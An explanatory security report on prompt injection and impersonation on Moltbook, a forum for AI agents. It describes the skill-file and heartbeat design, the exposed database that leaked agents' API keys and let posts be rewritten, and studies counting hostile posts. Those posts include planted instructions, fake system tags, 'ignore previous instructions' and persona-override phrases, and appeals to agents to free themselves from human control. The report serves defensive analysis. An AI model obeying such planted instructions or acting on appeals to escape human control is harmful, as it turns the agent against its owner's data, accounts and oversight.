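# Prompt Injection and Content Provenance on Platforms Where AI Agents Post

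## How agents read and write on shared platforms, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads input, decides what to do and acts through tools such as a web browser, a posting interface or a shell (a command line for running programs). Many agents now read and write on shared platforms, which are places where many agents or people can leave text that other agents later read. Examples include social networks built for agents, public code repositories and shared file stores. Shared platforms can also form without being planned. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents traded messages on a board that nobody had approved, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

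Anyone who can write on a shared platform can attempt prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent's model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction against the wishes of the person the agent works for. They can also attempt impersonation, which means making a post appear to come from another agent or person. Impersonation helps prompt injection succeed because a request looks more legitimate when it seems to come from a party the agent already deals with. Content provenance, the record of where a text came from and what has happened to it since, is supposed to help against both. How much it helps depends on where the attacker interferes as a post travels from its author to a reader.

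The post in this example is on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought in March. Only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote there, in topic groups called submolts, while humans look on. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts by some 120,000 agents, along with 6.7 million comments, from roughly the site's first 40 days. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* that Moltbook's own count of registered agents passed 2.8 million within three weeks. Most accounts therefore seem never to have posted.

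Many of the agents that did post run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs continuously on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Owners often give it access to their email, calendar and files. This access makes it useful, but it also means a hostile post on Moltbook can do real harm.

### From the author to the database

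The writing agent, which we will call TideTable, joins Moltbook because its owner sends it a link to the site's skill file, a text file of instructions that an agent loads to learn how to use a service. Simon Willison (2026) quoted the file in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after the site launched. It contains commands for saving the file and its companion files to the agent's own folder, followed by example requests for registering an account, reading posts and writing them. These requests go through Moltbook's API, the interface that programs use instead of pages and buttons. To install the skill, the model does little more than read the file and follow its instructions.

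An agent registers by sending one request with a name and a short description, according to a copy of an early skill file on Playbooks, a directory of agent skills. The server replies with an API key and a claim link, and TideTable doesn't have to prove anything about itself to get them. Its owner is then supposed to open the link and confirm ownership by email and with a post on X. But the account exists before anybody claims it, and many accounts stay unclaimed. In June 2026, Moltbook's front page listed about 207,000 human-verified agents out of 2.9 million registered.

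The API key is a bearer token, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it act as the account, because the platform checks the key and not who is using it.

To publish, TideTable sends the server a title, the text, the name of a submolt and the key. The server looks up the account that goes with the key and saves the text in its database beside that account's name. That name, which the server added, is then all that connects TideTable to its words. From 25 February, an agent also had to solve a small maths puzzle before its post became public.

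### From the database to another agent

Another agent must then read the post, which it does without being asked. OpenClaw has a heartbeat, a scheduled task that wakes the agent at intervals, and the Moltbook skill uses it to make the agent fetch and process new posts.

Published accounts differ on how often this happens. *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, by the security firm Tenable, gives an interval of four hours, as does Willison. Zenity, a company that sells protection for AI agents, gives 30 minutes. Distinguishing between two intervals and checking the dates resolves the difference.

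OpenClaw runs the first clock, which by default triggers every 30 minutes, or every hour for owners who connect to Anthropic's models by certain login methods, according to its documentation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives nearly the same defaults. Each time, the software sends the model a fixed message in the place where a message from the owner would go. The message begins "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists" and includes an instruction to follow the file strictly. HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist on the owner's machine.

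The second clock is an entry that the agent adds to this checklist when it installs the Moltbook skill. Under this entry, the agent fetches a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follows it if enough time has passed since its last visit. When Willison copied the entry on 30 January, the minimum interval was four hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the interval changed to 30 minutes on 5 February. A typical agent woke every half hour, so in the first week it visited Moltbook about every eighth time it woke, and from 5 February it could visit every time. An agent that had joined earlier and never refreshed its own checklist would presumably have kept the four-hour interval.

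During a visit, the agent requests the latest posts, and the server's reply includes TideTable's text. OpenClaw places that text in the model's context, which is all the text the model is given when it produces its next output. By default, a heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so the context also holds the history of the owner's conversations with the agent. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a full history is about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words). The owner can switch on an option to use a fresh, isolated session of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead, which the documentation describes mainly as a way to save money. The documentation also says that, by default, OpenClaw doesn't send the result of a heartbeat to any outside chat, so an owner may see nothing of what the agent read or did.

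### Why a model has no wall between data and instructions

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. OpenClaw's standing instructions, the owner's request from this morning, the Moltbook checklist and TideTable's post are all parts of that sequence.

Older software had a similar problem, but it had a clean fix. A program can send a database the command and the values separately, so the database treats a malicious "name" typed into a web form as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such second channel. Markers in the sequence show where a user's message or a tool's output begins, and developers train their models to give tool output less authority. This training often works, but it can fail on wording that the developers did not foresee. In January 2026, Willison judged that the newest models had become better at spotting and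 refusing malicious instructions but remained "a very long way from being guaranteed safe".

Moltbook makes the problem worse because agents are meant to take part by following text from the internet. Willison pointed out that every connected agent depends on the site's owner staying honest and the server staying uncompromised. Zerhoudi and colleagues offer some evidence of how much the site can influence agents' behavior. Around 1 March, the site replaced its heartbeat.md with a version containing the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. This before-and-after comparison has only four days of data after the change, and the site rewrote much else in the file at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from that line. Perhaps more telling, every posting example in the archived files used the submolt "general", and 63.4%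 of all posts ended up there because agents copied the example, although nothing in the files required it.

Agents do not obey everything they read. The same files had long contained friendly advice to upvote good posts, and the agents mostly ignored it. When the advice became an explicit step in the checklist, the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. An instruction's placement and phrasing both matter, and an attacker's instruction inside a post is in a less influential position than one in the checklist. Researchers have to measure how often such instructions work.

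### Four points of attack

An attacker can interfere with the post's journey at registration, at the token, in the database, or by simply writing the post.

Registration does not keep out accounts that misrepresent who is posting. Tenable's researcher used a coding assistant to build a small program that sent the same requests an agent would send, then registered a few accounts and started posting. The researcher worried that typing errors would reveal a human author, but nobody seemed to notice. There is also little to stop one person from running Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that appear to be independent. Zenity calls creating extra accounts trivial. The claim step shows at most that somebody controls an account on X, and a human with a language model can also solve the maths puzzle.

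A thief can skip registration by stealing TideTable's API key, because the server treats any request with that key as coming from TideTable. A copy of the skill file at skills.cat's *moltbook bot* warns, "Your API key is your identity," and tells agents never to send the key to any other site. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found API keys in public posts, and Tenable notes that keys also leaked from Moltbook's own database. ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills, flags the skill's advice to keep the key in an unencrypted file. The rule against sending the key elsewhere is also weak because it is text in the agent's context, just as a hostile post arguing for an exception would be.

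The third opening comes after publication. Anyone who can write to the database, whether an employee or an intruder, can change TideTable's words and leave its name beside them. Moltbook's database was open to outsiders in its first days. A reading agent has nothing to compare the new text with. Even the site's official instructions had this problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues had to rely on copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to find out when Moltbook had changed those files. They could date the March rewrite only approximately, because the archive first captured it on 5 March.

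The attacker may instead be TideTable's owner. Then the post is hostile even though the account is real, the rightful owner holds the key and the text is exactly what its author wrote. Tenable's researcher received three replies to one early post. One invited the account to join a "church" by running an install command, another asked for a cryptocurrency wallet, and the third asked it to run a command to look at a marketplace for bots. Elsewhere on the site, comments urged agents to replace their own instructions with the text supplied. Tenable saw no sign that attackers were taking over agents in bulk. The researcher's own attempts to get agents to run commands had little success, but such comments take very little effort to write.

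### What each kind of check would catch

People who discuss these attacks often say that agents need "verified identity", which runs several different checks together.

Authentication checks that a writer is who it claims to be. At registration, that would mean asking for proof that TideTable belongs to the person or company it names. When TideTable posts, the platform checks the key.

Authorization means deciding what an authenticated party may do or command. Moltbook has had some authorization rules since 8 February, when it limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new submolt in their first 24 hours. These rules cover what TideTable may do on the site, but not whether it may give orders to somebody else's agent. Only the reading agent or its owner can decide that.

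A text has integrity if it has not changed since its author wrote it, so an integrity check compares the text received with the text sent. Provenance is broader and would record which account wrote the post, with which key and when, and every edit since.

| Attack | Authentication | Authorization | Integrity | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False author at registration | Catches it, if registration demands real proof of identity | Limits what the new account can do | Finds nothing wrong | Helps only if the record starts from a proven identity |
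| Stolen token | Finds nothing wrong, because the key is genuine | Gives the thief the account's rights and no more | Finds nothing wrong | May show an unusual time or machine |
| Stored text changed later | Finds nothing wrong with the original author | Blocks the edit, if the database restricts who can write | Catches it | Shows who made the edit, if the editor cannot alter the record too |
| Hostile post by a truthful author | Finds nothing wrong | Catches it, if the reading agent takes no orders from posts | Finds nothing wrong | Shows afterwards who wrote it |

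Several designs for securing these platforms use digital signatures. An author computes a signature from a text with a private key, a secret that the author never has to send to anyone. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the signer held the private key and the text has not changed by a single character since it was signed. A server checks a bearer token only when it receives a request, and the token leaves nothing on the post that a reader could check later. With a signature, even the platform's operator cannot alter the text unnoticed, and an intruder who copies the platform's database finds no private keys in it.

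A valid signature does not show whose key made it, so somebody has to vouch that the public key belongs to TideTable. It also does not show whether a human or a model wrote the text, or whether other posts are missing. Anyone who steals the private key can sign posts as TideTable. The signature will also be valid if TideTable itself signs a post asking other agents for their owners' passwords.

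## The open database at Moltbook, January and February 2026

In Moltbook's first days, one missing security setting left the agents' tokens and the stored posts open to anyone on the internet. Moltbook kept its accounts, posts and messages with Supabase, which provides ready-made PostgreSQL databases. Schlicht had said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left the programming to an AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security researcher, and Wiz, a cloud security company, found the flaw independently.

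### Why a public key is normally harmless

On many websites, the browser connects only to the site's server, and only the server connects to the database. Supabase also lets the browser query the database directly. This requires the page's JavaScript (the code that the browser downloads and runs) to contain the database's address and a key, which Supabase calls the publishable key. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the company's researchers found both within minutes while browsing Moltbook like ordinary visitors.

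Unlike an agent's secret API key, the publishable key is the same for every visitor. It only identifies which customer's Supabase database a request is for, so finding it is not in itself a breach.

The protection comes from Row Level Security, or RLS, which a site's developer switches on for each table in the database. The developer writes rules, called policies, that set which rows a given kind of user may read, add, change or delete. A sensible policy for Moltbook's posts would let everybody read them but nobody change them with the publishable key. The table of agents would need no public policy, because PostgreSQL denies access by default once RLS is on.

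Wiz tested this by using the publishable key to request the names and API keys of three agents. The researchers received the API keys of some of the site's most popular agents. With RLS on, they should have received an empty list or an error. They then requested tables that didn't exist, and the error messages included the names of real ones. Using these error messages and GraphQL, a query language that can list what a database contains, they mapped the whole database and counted about 4.75 million exposed records.

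O'Reilly thought Moltbook had either never enabled RLS on the agents table or never written any policies for it. The first explanation fits better, since a table with RLS on and no policies would have returned nothing.

Moltbook also stored the keys as plain text, so anyone who read them could use them immediately. A platform can instead store a hash of each key, which is easy to compute from the key but practically impossible to reverse. The server can still check a key by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash. After the exposure, Treblle, which sells API management tools, published sample code that keeps hashed keys in a separate table. An intruder who read such a table could not have used the hashes to post, but hashing would not have stopped anyone from rewriting posts.

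### Two discoveries and four repairs

O'Reilly was already in touch with Schlicht about a different flaw. He had tricked Grok, xAI's chatbot, into signing up for a Moltbook account, and he offered to help with the site's security. According to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI," and asked for whatever O'Reilly had. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI. A day passed without another reply, and then he found the open database.

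404 Media checked O'Reilly's claim by viewing the list of agents' keys and then, with his permission, using the exposed access to update his Moltbook account. O'Reilly also warned people on X. *Security Flaw in AI Agent Social Network Moltbook Exposes Risks* (Willing, 2026) quotes him as saying that every agent, as far as he could see, "is currently exposed". If the database was still open when he posted this, he also alerted strangers to the exposure.

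Wiz contacted Moltbook on the same day, 31 January, and later credited O'Reilly with also finding the misconfiguration. Neither Wiz nor O'Reilly has said exactly when they first saw the open database, so it isn't clear who found it first. Wiz published a detailed timeline of the repairs.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook through a direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that the agents table is open |
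| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still modify posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks writing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including one of sign-up emails |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

The final repair came less than three hours after the report, which is fast for a Saturday night, but the order of the repairs matters. The first two dealt mostly with information that outsiders should never have seen. Posts were meant to be public, so a check for tables that strangers could read wouldn't have revealed a problem with them. For 75 minutes after the first repair, strangers could still rewrite any post on the site, but they could no longer fetch tokens from the agents table, so an owner who checked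 whether the keys were still exposed would have been reassured.

Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, demonstrated this by editing a live post. He sent the database a request containing the publishable key, the post's identifier, and a new title and text that included his X handle and the words "responsible disclosure test". The change went through without any agent's token. Nagli could not restore the original text after Moltbook blocked writing, so his test stayed on the site until Moltbook's team deleted it a few hours later.

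O'Reilly told 404 Media that two statements in SQL, the standard language for database commands, would have protected the API keys. That may well be true of the keys, but securing the whole site took four rounds of fixes, and Wiz found new vulnerabilities after the second and third.

Wiz and O'Reilly connected the mistake to vibe coding, building software by telling an AI what you want and accepting the code it writes. Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that his team had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. O'Reilly added that people like Supabase because they can set it up by clicking through menus, without writing SQL. He cautioned, when discussing flaws he had found in OpenClaw, that experienced developers also overlook security.

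### A false new post and a changed old one

The open database allowed two attacks that are easy to run together, because both put false words under an agent's name.

In the first, an attacker copies TideTable's API key from the agents table and sends Moltbook an ordinary request to publish a post. The server accepts the key and puts TideTable's name on the post. The attacker also benefits from TideTable's reputation, including its karma, the score an account builds up from other agents' votes. One agent in Wiz's sample, KingMolt, had a karma score of 502,223. The attacker could also use the key to send private messages as TideTable.

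The false post, however, is a new item with a new date, no votes and no comments. It appears on TideTable's profile, where the owner can see a post that the agent has no record of sending. The request also goes through the site's normal posting system, so any limits and filters the site has will apply to it.

In the second attack, the intruder replaces the text of a post TideTable has already published, directly in the database, as Nagli did. This doesn't require TideTable's key. If the intruder changes nothing else, the post keeps its author, date, web address, votes and comments. Limits on how often an account may post don't apply, because the request never passes through the posting system.

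This is much harder for readers to notice, because no new post appears on TideTable's profile. An agent that sees only the altered version has no earlier copy to compare it with, and an agent that read the original has little reason to read it again. TideTable probably won't check either, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors on Moltbook never returned to their own threads.

The votes also become misleading after an edit, because they were cast for the earlier text. An attacker could change one link in a popular post about setting up a tool and leave the praise underneath. Readers might spot a clumsy edit if existing comments referred to points no longer in the post, but the comments would be little help in detecting a small one. Until the second repair, an attacker could also change the votes themselves.

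Many agents would never see an edit to an old post, though, because they ask for recent posts on a routine visit. An attacker would reach more of them by editing a post that was still new or near the top of a popular list.

Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, warned that "potentially millions of agents" could read and act on instructions planted in a post. That estimate seems too high, because Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents at the time, most registered accounts never posted, and Tenable's researcher had little success getting agents to run commands. A much smaller number of compromised agents could still do serious damage.

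### How much was exposed

Wiz counted 1.5 million API tokens, one for every registered agent, and 4.75 million records of all kinds. Reuters reported more than a million credentials, and O'Reilly gave a figure of 1.49 million records, close to Wiz's token count.

The number of tokens is a poor measure of how many working agents were at risk. Nagli told Nolan that he could have registered a million agents in minutes, and the database listed only about 17,000 human owners. But the token count does show that no account was safe. O'Reilly pointed out that the exposed keys included one for the agent of Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI with 1.9 million followers on X. A thief could have used it to post a cryptocurrency scam under the agent's name.

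The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, stored without encryption. Some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys. This exposure extended beyond Moltbook, which could replace its own tokens but could not cancel keys issued by OpenAI.

The sources differ most on the number of email addresses exposed. Wiz gives a total of 35,000. Reuters reported the addresses of "more than 6,000 owners" in a story The Sunday Guardian ran as *'Moltbook' social media site for AI agents had big security hole* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000.

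These figures probably count different groups of people. Wiz found 29,631 addresses in a separate table of people who had signed up for early access to a planned developer product. Adding roughly 6,000 owners gives a little over 35,000, and the sign-up table alone rounds to 30,000. The owners table had more than 17,000 entries, but Wiz's published query selected only those with a non-empty email field, which suggests that many owners had no address on file. Wiz has not confirmed this explanation.

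### What is known about abuse

Nobody has publicly identified a malicious intruder. NHIMG, a group that trains companies to manage the credentials of software and AI agents, compared the published accounts and found no confirmation that anyone but the researchers had downloaded the database in bulk.

This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the publishable key was in every visitor's browser and an intruder who only copied tokens would not have changed anything on the site. It is also uncertain how long the database was open. If RLS was missing from the start, it was open for about four days, when Moltbook was one of the most talked-about sites on the internet.

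Other sources make stronger claims about impersonation. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some humans appeared to be hijacking the site and posing as AIs. NHIMG cites a March TechCrunch story reporting that people had used the exposed credentials to pose as agents, and that some of the alarming posts that went viral were made this way. The expert quoted in the story, Ian Ahl of the security company Permiso, said that "you could grab any token you wanted". The researchers had already shown that tokens were easy to steal, and Ahl's statement doesn't tie any particular post to a stolen one.

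A human did not need a stolen token to post, as Tenable's test accounts showed, so a human-written post was not necessarily made through the open database. Stolen tokens would matter most for posts under the name of an established agent whose owner later denied writing them, and none of these reports documents such a case. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) concluded that it was impossible to know how many posts came from outsiders using the flaw. Wiz's own test is the only confirmed case of a post being altered while the database was open.

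### Whether Moltbook replaced the tokens

Stolen tokens could still work after the database was closed. Anyone who had copied TideTable's key on 30 January could have kept posting with it in February, unless Moltbook had cancelled the key and issued a new one.

VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that Moltbook took the site offline for a time and forced a reset of all agent keys, but it gives no source for this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site was down for about 44 hours and that every agent had to authenticate again when the site returned on 3 February. Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, used the interruption to test a method for telling agents that post on a schedule from those that humans prompt.

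Li's account, however, dates the start of the shutdown to 31 January in one place and to 1 February in another, and only the later date fits a 44-hour gap that ended on 3 February. Li's data also include 101 comments posted by four very active accounts on 2 February, even though the site should have been down all that day.

Li also explains inconsistently who came back first. One passage says that agents running on a schedule returned late because their owners had to notice the problem and enter new tokens. Another says that these agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human operators did. If Moltbook had cancelled every token, no agent could have resumed posting until a person or program gave it a new one.

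Wiz's timeline lists neither a shutdown nor a reset, but it ends at 01:00 on 1 February and would not show a later reset. 404 Media's report doesn't mention one, and NHIMG found no confirmation in its review. Owners may not have been able to change their agents' keys themselves, since BeyondMachines, a security news site, advised them to do so if Moltbook made it possible. A general reset seems more likely than not, but a statement from Moltbook would be much better evidence than either of the sources that report it.

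Resetting the keys safely would also have been difficult. Moltbook would have had to give each new key to the right person, but the claim tokens and verification codes it used to connect agents with their owners had also been exposed. Unclaimed accounts had no confirmed owner to receive a key. Even a perfect reset would have left earlier false posts and altered texts in place.

### After the sale to Meta

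On 10 March 2026, less than six weeks after the repairs, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the price and that Schlicht and his business partner, Ben Parr, would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, a Meta AI division. Meta's spokesperson praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory" and promised "secure agentic experiences", but did not explain what would make them secure.

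*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected data through Moltbook's API until 29 March, by which time the platform reported 2,364,747 posts and 14,283,289 comments. The paper describes the site working much as it had in January, with agents connecting through a public API and no restriction on human participation.

Moltbook introduced the limits on new accounts and the maths puzzle in February, before Meta bought it. These are the only known changes to who could post and how often. Neither would have stopped someone with direct write access to the database, because both apply only to requests that go through the posting system. Reports of the sale mention no change to how Moltbook stores keys or protects old posts. Meta may have made such changes privately, but there was no published evidence of them.

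## How many Moltbook posts were attacks on agents

Anyone with a Moltbook account could attack agents by putting a hostile instruction in an ordinary post, without needing the open database. Researchers have tried to count these posts, and their published rates range from 0.35% to 27.6%. Both figures come from datasets of more than two million items. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers chose to count, and the higher figures include a lot of unpleasant content that isn't an attack on an agent.

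### What the researchers counted

The longest record comes from the Moltbook Observatory, a program that researchers at the Norwegian research group Simula use to collect new posts through Moltbook's API. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) covers the first three days of data. It reports 506 posts with instructions planted for agents and rates the overall risk "critical". *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) flags 9,247 of the 2.6 million posts collected by mid-April. The software used to flag them searches for 11 text patterns, including phrases addressed to any AI agent reading the post, commands for Moltbook's API, fake system tags and requests to ignore earlier instructions.

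In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran a broader detector on the first nine days of the same archive. They used a detector that matches patterns for seven types of attack, including social engineering (manipulating the reader through a story or an appeal), data theft and anti-human rhetoric. They report that attacks made up about 4% of all content, but the 15,915 attacks they counted are 3.3% of all posts and comments.

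Keane (*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) collected a separate set of posts and comments for a master's project at the National College of Ireland. Keane's keywords for flagging items cover seven categories, including commercial promotion. In a smaller first sample, about two thirds of the flagged items were "persona overrides", which tell a model to take on a different identity.

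*When Agents Talk* (2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, used a language model to sort posts in two steps. The model first judged 18.28% of posts not to be benign. It then labelled 3.7% of all posts toxic (insults and harassment), 12.88% manipulative (such as fear appeals and demands for obedience) and 1.48% malicious (such as scams and credential theft), while 0.22% received no second label. The company's 74 classes of malicious behavior cover only the 1.48%. The largest group of these posts was a trading-signal scam and the next largest was misinformation about the collapse of civilization, neither of which has to target an agent.

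Jiang and colleagues found 27% of about 44,000 posts harmful, according to *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues later used almost the same definitions and reached 27.6%. The second result is not independent of the first, because Zerhoudi and colleagues started from Jiang's labelled posts. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gave every new item the label of the nearest cluster. They describe the original labels as the work of two human experts, but the description published with the data, *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations*, attributes them to the language model GPT-5.2.

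| Study | Period in 2026 | Sample | What it counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 28–31 January | 19,802 posts | Instructions planted for agents | Text patterns | 506 (2.6%) |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January–14 April | 2,615,098 posts | Instructions planted for agents | 11 text patterns | 9,247 (0.35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Seven types of attack | Text patterns | 15,915 (3.3%) |
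| Keane | From February | 66,419 posts and 70,595 comments | Seven categories, including promotion | Keywords, adjusted after a manual review of 500 items | 13,799 (10.07%) |
| 10a Labs | 28 January–13 February | 228,684 posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content | Language model, with expert review | 41,793 (18.28%) |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content | Similarity to labelled posts | 688,418 (27.6%) |

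A seventh figure is easy to confuse with the 10a Labs result of 18.28%, but the similarity is a coincidence. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, classed 18.4% of 39,026 posts as "action-inducing". They used a word list to find posts that tell the reader to do something, which would include a harmless guide to setting up a calendar.

### Why the rates differ

Zhang and colleagues report that social engineering made up 31.9% of the attacks they found and prompt injection made up 3.7%. These figures are among the most quoted, but they are shares of attacks. Social engineering made up about 1% of all posts and comments, and prompt injection about 0.12%.

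The 3.7% is also low because Zhang and colleagues count "API injection" separately, and it makes up 61.5% of the attacks they found. Riegler and Gautam define API injection as putting executable API commands in a post, hoping other agents will run them. This is prompt injection in the usual sense, and the 11 prompt injection patterns in the later Observatory study include it. Combining the two categories gives about 10,400 items, or 2% of the content. Zhang and colleagues also searched the same data with a second list of patterns, meant mainly to find leaked secrets, and found 5,105 matches for "agent manipulation", including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Their main detector had found only about 590 prompt injections.

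A more basic problem is that pattern matching can't tell an attack from a discussion of one. A post that quotes an attack to warn others will match the same patterns as the attack itself. Keane reports 1,877 appearances of the keyword "DAN", the name of a well-known prompt for getting a model to ignore its rules, but agents can also use the word when they discuss such prompts. Zhang and colleagues' example of prompt injection is a post about a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, with working code to exploit it. The code could do damage, but the post is closer to an irresponsible bug report than to a hidden instruction.

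A language model can take context into account, but it still has to apply vague categories. Experts at 10a Labs reviewed about 400 of the model's labels and disagreed most often about "manipulative" posts. The company acknowledges that this category, which accounts for 70% of the posts counted in the 18.28% figure, may be too broad.

The choice of classifier affects the measured rate even when the definitions match. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 7.2% of their items malicious, nearly five times the rate 10a Labs found. The comments and extra weeks in their data may explain some of the difference. But their method also labelled 48% of the items about economics malicious, and it could easily have placed ordinary talk about cryptocurrency near the labelled scams. The 10a Labs figure is probably more reliable because a cybersecurity expert there reviewed the posts that its model flagged as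 malicious.

### A few accounts and a few minutes

On 31 January, before Moltbook had any test meant to keep humans out, two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 7,179 hostile or deceptive posts. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both. One burst contained 4,999 posts in one minute. If the classifier flagged all 7,179, these two accounts produced 17% of the harmful posts in a study of more than 39,500 accounts, and the overall rate of harmful posts would be 15.6% without them.

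Other studies found similar concentration. Ten of the 30,528 authors in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data wrote 20.5% of the harmful items. In Riegler and Gautam's early sample, one account wrote 17 of the 28 comments containing API commands. A rate measured on Moltbook therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes a few busy accounts on a few busy days.

The count also depends on how fast the researchers collected posts. By default, the Observatory fetches 50 posts every two minutes, which is enough on a normal day but not when many arrive at once. Of the 7,179 posts, 1,884 contained imitation system tags and API commands meant to get upvotes and follows from readers, and more than 1,000 of those appeared within one minute. Riegler and Gautam's sample has only 60 posts of any kind from thehackerman and 506 injections in total, so it must have missed most of this campaign.

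10a Labs collected the campaign's posts but may have misclassified most of them. Its largest group of malicious posts had about 207 members, but the campaign's 1,884 nearly identical posts would have formed a much larger group. Unless the researchers removed duplicates before grouping, the classifier must have given most of these posts a milder label. In that case, the 1.48% figure leaves out one of the clearest attacks on agents in the dataset.

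Keane also argues that one account, moltshellbroker, inflated the rate in the first sample to 18.85% by posting 27% of the flagged items, and that a larger sample brought the rate down to 10.07%. But the first sample had 4,209 flagged items out of 47,735, which is 8.8%, so the rate rose in the larger one. Keane then puts the account's share of the larger sample at 3.1%, or about 430 items. But that sample was supposed to extend the first, in which the account already had 1,137. The published totals do give a rate of 10.07%, though it still includes advertising.

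### Why rare attacks are hard to count

Even a good classifier can overcount attacks when they are rare. Suppose agents publish 6,600 posts in a day, roughly the rate in Riegler and Gautam's sample, and 0.5% of them are attacks. That makes 33 attacks and 6,567 harmless posts. A classifier that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts will flag about 30 attacks and 66 harmless posts.

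More than two thirds of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the classifier labels 99% of harmless posts correctly. A researcher who counted every flag as an attack would report an attack rate of about 1.5%, three times the true rate. If 10% of posts were attacks, the same classifier would produce 594 correct flags and 59 false alarms.

A researcher can correct for this if the classifier's error rates are known. Let *p* be the true share of attacks, *s* the share of attacks that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. The share of all posts flagged, *r*, is then

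*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, *r* is 1.445%, and the formula returns the true 0.5%. But the result depends heavily on *f*. If the classifier really flagged 1.4% of harmless posts instead of 1%, the same number of flags would mean only 0.05% of posts were attacks. A check of 400 harmless posts would produce about four false alarms at the 1% rate and five or six at the 1.4% rate, so telling the two rates apart would take a manual review of thousands of posts.

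The true rate of attacks could be higher or lower than 0.35%. Gautam and colleagues state that they have not measured how often their patterns are right or how many attacks they miss. If the patterns wrongly matched about one in every 280 harmless posts, those errors could account for all 9,247 flags. The patterns could also have missed many attacks, because an attacker can avoid a fixed list of phrases by rewording an instruction.

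Even when the rate of attacks is low, an agent that reads many posts is likely to come across one. If 0.35% of posts are attacks, an agent that reads 500 posts at random has about an 83% chance of reading at least one attack. An agent that checks the site every half hour can reach 500 posts fairly quickly.

### Whether agents rewarded the attacks

Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts had a mean score of 309.3, about six times the mean of 51.3 for other posts, and conclude that the platform amplifies attacks. This is probably the least reliable of their main findings, because a handful of posts could have produced it.

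Zhang and colleagues describe the site's four highest-scoring posts as social engineering, mostly appeals to agents to "awaken" and free themselves from human control, but the detector can't have counted all four as attacks. The other averages in their paper imply that it flagged about 5,600 posts, or 4.1% of all posts, which may be where the figure of 4% came from. At an average of 309.3 points each, those 5,600 posts would have about 1.7 million points in total, while the top four alone have 2.8 million, with between 586,000 and 731,000 each.

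If it counted the top two posts, they would account for 1.46 million of the 1.7 million points. The remaining attack posts would average about 50 points, almost the same as ordinary posts.

The scores are also suspect, because the post with the exploit code showed how to send 50 votes at once and the open database had let outsiders change votes. In Gautam and colleagues' later archive, the highest score for any post is 8,014, and they don't explain what happened to the scores above half a million. Zenity Labs found posts that had stayed in leading positions for more than 17 days, many of them showing between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. Such scores and comment counts are weak evidence of how many agents an attack persuaded.

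### From a bait post to a cryptocurrency wallet

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attack that shows how an attacker tries to reach an agent's tools. It began with an emotional story, in which an agent account claimed that its human owner abused it and that, in revenge, it would publish the owner's private key for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Zenity Labs thinks the story may have been aimed at agents with cryptocurrency skills.

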